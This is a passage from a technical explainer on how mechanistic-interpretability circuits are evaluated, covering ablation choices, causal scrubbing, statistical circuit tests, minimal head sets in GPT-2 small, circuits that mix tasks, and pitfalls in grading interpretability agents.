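Some ways of replacing the activations outside a circuit answer different questions about the model. Average activations from similar prompts still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Zeros remove that information, so the circuit must also include the components that make the model output a name. The two methods could therefore find different circuits that are both correct.

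Miller and colleagues showed that whether an edge belongs to a circuit can depend on what replaces its activation in the test. They used Tracr models, tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so we know exactly what they compute. One model calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x", and one of its edges matters only because it carries information about position. Replacing that edge's activation with zeros destroys the information, so the edge counts as part of the circuit. Replacing it with the activation from another prompt changes nothing, because that activation carries the same position information, so under this test the edge does not belong to the circuit.

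Conmy and colleagues included such edges in the correct circuits when they compared ACDC with two other search methods, although all three methods used or approximated replacements from other prompts. None of the methods fully recovered these supposedly correct circuits. Miller and colleagues then redefined the correct circuits to match the kind of replacement and made all three methods work on edges. With these changes, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

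More generally, Miller and colleagues warn that grading an automated method against a known circuit can be misleading if researchers found that circuit with a different kind of replacement from the one the method uses. The method may lose points for correctly leaving out an edge that its own replacement makes irrelevant.

Other choices in computing the score, such as whether to divide before averaging, don't correspond to any question about how GPT-2 small chooses a name. A score that changes a lot with these choices isn't precise enough to rank two circuits that differ by a few percentage points.

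### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests mostly check the causal claim that certain components are enough to produce the behaviour. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests the interpretive claim about what each component does. The researcher states which properties of the input each component responds to, then replaces the component's activation with one from a different input that shares those properties. If the explanation is right, the model should behave as before.

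Suppose we claim that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name. Then replacing their outputs with those from a prompt that has an unrelated name in the same position should not change the logit difference. Wang and colleagues did this experiment for other reasons, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. The claim fails because the heads also pass on information about the name itself.

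A full causal scrub treats each path through the model separately, so one component's output can be replaced with different values depending on where it goes. Miller and colleagues consider the method rigorous but often impractical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Which circuits pass strict tests

A faithfulness score also doesn't tell us how high is high enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the score with statistical tests that a circuit either passes or fails. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

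- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the prompts. The test allows anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance on the same prompts.
- **Minimality:** every edge should matter more than an irrelevant one. To find out how much irrelevant edges matter, the test adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of its new edges and measures the change. It repeats this up to 10,000 times, and each real edge should have a larger effect than 90% of the random ones.

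Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four circuits found in trained transformers. Two of the four are the name and year circuits in GPT-2 small. The other two, from smaller models, continue repeated sequences (induction) and complete Python documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
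| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Name circuit | fail | fail | fail |
| Year circuit | fail | fail | fail |

Some of these failures are more serious than others. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model, not by how much, so a circuit that was slightly worse on every prompt would fail, while one with huge errors in both directions could pass. The independence test may detect something unrelated to the circuit. If GPT-2 small generally assigns "Mary" a higher probability than "John", that bias could affect both the full model and what remains after removing the circuit.

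Passing these two tests is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes whenever the data don't show a statistically significant problem. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

In their minimality test, Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in GPT-2's year circuit and about 20% of those in its name circuit without making either less faithful. Wang and colleagues had found that every head in the name circuit mattered, but they usually tested a head after removing related ones. The new test removes an edge from an otherwise intact circuit, where backup heads contribute little. Whether backup heads belong in the circuit depends on whether we want to explain only the model's normal behaviour or also its behaviour when damaged.

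Two easier tests compare a circuit with random ones. The name and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing either circuit also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. Both circuits therefore contain much of what matters for their tasks, though neither is an exact or minimal account.

In the removal test, replacing either circuit's activations with those from an altered prompt did more damage than replacing the entire model's. One possible reason is that replacing everything leaves the model with no preference between the two names, while replacing only the circuit can leave components that favour the wrong one. The effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues replaced the activations with zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

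### Three heads or 26

*Same behavior, different mechanism* looks for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. It uses pairs of name-task prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, so their correct answers differ. At the final "to", it replaces the outputs of a chosen set of heads with their outputs on the other prompt, then recomputes the rest of the computation at that position. The replacement succeeds if the model now scores the other prompt's answer above the original one.

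For each model, the experiment tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 heads with the largest individual effects. Testing each subset on 2,048 pairs of prompts took 33.6 million interventions per model. In GPT-2 small, 11 of the 14 heads belong to the 2022 name circuit, which gives that circuit some independent support.

The table shows how often the best set of each size succeeded. The five comparison models have GPT-2 small's architecture plus an extra scaling of the attention scores, and differ from one another only in their random seed.

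| Model | One head | Two heads | Three heads | Four heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 98.2% |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

At a 90% threshold, GPT-2 small needs three heads and each of the other models needs two. To check whether the choice of 14 heads had missed a smaller set, the study also tested every pair among all 144 heads. No pair was enough in GPT-2 small, and exactly one pair was enough in each of the others.

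GPT-2 small's three heads are L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, all S-inhibition heads. This result is consistent with the 26-head circuit because the two experiments test different things. Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads outside their circuit, so the circuit had to detect the repeated name, pass that information on and copy the right name by itself. In the newer experiment, everything outside the set of three heads keeps working. The outputs from the other prompt already contain the result of detecting the repetition, and the name movers can still act on it. The three heads are enough to pass this information on, but they can't do the whole task alone.

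The number of heads needed depends on the threshold. At 95%, two of the five comparison models need three heads instead of two, and GPT-2 small needs four of the 14. In the model with seed 21, the number needed at this threshold rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. This happened because small changes in the heads' success rate took it across the threshold twice.

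The percentages are exact for these 2,048 prompt pairs. If we treat the pairs as a sample of all such prompts, the margin of error on 90.5% is about 1.3 percentage points, so we can't be sure that GPT-2 small's three heads would exceed 90% on all of them. GPT-2 small's best pair of heads succeeds less than half the time, while the other models' best pairs succeed more than 90% of the time, and that difference is too large to be sampling error. But the random seed may not explain it, since OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately, on different data. Only the differences among the other five models are clearly due to the seed.

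Picking the best of many sets and scoring it on the same prompts also inflates its score. When the study set thresholds half a percentage point above what any set could achieve, a set still appeared to pass 38% of the time under a simple estimate from 100 prompts, and 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts. The study proposes a test that keeps sampling until the chance of a false claim is below 5%. The number of interventions it needs depends on how close the success rate is to the threshold. With a 90% threshold, the test typically needed 391 interventions for the model with seed 81 but 93,916 for GPT-2 small.

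### One circuit can combine several mechanisms

None of these tests checks whether the set of prompts was well chosen. The circuits that Rai and colleagues found for one version of the name task in GPT-2 small often failed on another. They also mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks and searched for a single circuit on the mixture.

The two tasks in Llama-3.1-8B were addition and tracking which object is in which box. The faithfulness score is 1 if the circuit matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit.

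| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The third circuit is mostly a combination of the other two, with only 2% of its edges appearing in neither, yet it looks like a good explanation of both tasks. Rai and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that the model handles all the prompts the same way.

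One test covered 136 pairs of versions of the same task across the three models, checking whether the circuit for each version also worked on the other. Both circuits did in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. One of the largest drops was in Qwen2.5-7B, where a circuit for recalling the first box scored 0.93 on that box and 0.27 on the eighth.

These failures may not all reflect different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts to allow for chance, but this doesn't cover chance differences in the prompts used to find each circuit. The edges also differ less than the scores do. Pairs of circuits that worked in both directions had a median overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of 0.54, versus 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither.

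To address this, they group prompts with similar edge scores before searching, then find one circuit per group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms. This method would be worth trying on the original name prompts, because the circuit's score depends on which name comes first, which might be a sign of two partly different mechanisms.

### Rediscovering a published circuit

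Researchers have begun to use AI agents for circuit analysis, and the obvious way to test an agent is to check whether it reaches the published conclusions. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave the agent the components of a known circuit and 20 prompts, and it designed its own patching experiments to find out what each component did. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones.

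The agent did fairly well on six published circuits, three of them in GPT-2 small. But a simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own, did about equally well.

Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude about the name circuit without giving it any tools. Claude listed head numbers and their roles. It correctly named all the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads, but wrongly included L1H4 and L2H2 among the duplicate-token heads. GPT-5's answer was less accurate. It listed L7H6, which isn't in the circuit, as an S-inhibition head and left out three of the four real ones. It also said that L10H7 lowers the repeated name's logit, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it lowers the correct name's logit.

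The agent never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, and most descriptions avoided the published terms, so memorisation would be easy to miss. But memorisation doesn't fully explain the results. When Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled data, performance dropped sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was noise, so the agent must have been using the experiments to some extent. Performance changed little with less noise, which could mean that the agent relied on memory or that it could still detect the pattern.

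Rediscovering the name circuit is weak evidence that an agent can do interpretability research, because the agent may remember the head numbers. The comparison models with different random seeds would be a better test because those numbers wouldn't help, though the agent could still guess the general algorithm.

Published descriptions can also be wrong. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but in a check on 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent graded against the published label would lose points for reporting this accurately.

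Haklay and colleagues propose a test that does not rely on published labels. It swaps the weights of two heads and measures how much the model's predictions change, since heads with the same function should be interchangeable. They used this test to score groupings of heads in the name circuit on a scale from −1 to 1. The published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. LayerNorm may affect this measure, because a head moved to another layer reads the residual stream with a different LayerNorm scale. Two heads with the same function could then look different just because they are in different layers.

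### What a rerun includes

The treatment of LayerNorm isn't among the six choices that Miller and colleagues list, but it can also affect a faithfulness score. When we replace everything outside a circuit and rerun the model, every LayerNorm normally computes a new scale. Let $d_M$ and $d_C$ be the logit differences of the full model and the circuit before division by the final scale, and let $s_M$ and $s_C$ be the two scales. Leaving constant biases aside, the score on one prompt is

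$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{d_C/s_C}{d_M/s_M} = \frac{d_C}{d_M}\cdot\frac{s_M}{s_C}$$

Suppose the circuit writes only 78% as much in favour of the right name as the full model does. If the final LayerNorm scale also falls by 10%, the score is 0.78/0.9, or 87%. Mean ablation can shrink the scale, so this could plausibly happen, and it might contribute to scores above 100%. We could check by reporting the changes in the write and the scale separately, which requires no extra runs. The scales inside the model are harder to separate, because they also change where later heads attend. The LN-free model wouldn't have this problem, because all its scales are constant.

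The final scale hardly affects the experiment that found three heads in GPT-2 small, because success there depends only on which name has the higher logit.

A rerun therefore includes the effects of LayerNorm, though it doesn't isolate them. Comparing linear estimates that treat the scale the same way doesn't test those effects. Frozen-scale methods would all agree about a removal even when they get the sign of its effect wrong, as they would for part $d$ in the earlier example with the stream (3, 1, −1, −3).

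Agreement between a frozen-scale estimate and a tangent approximation is more informative, because only the tangent approximation accounts for a change in the scale. Both could still be wrong about the effect of removing a large component, since neither recomputes the scale after the removal.
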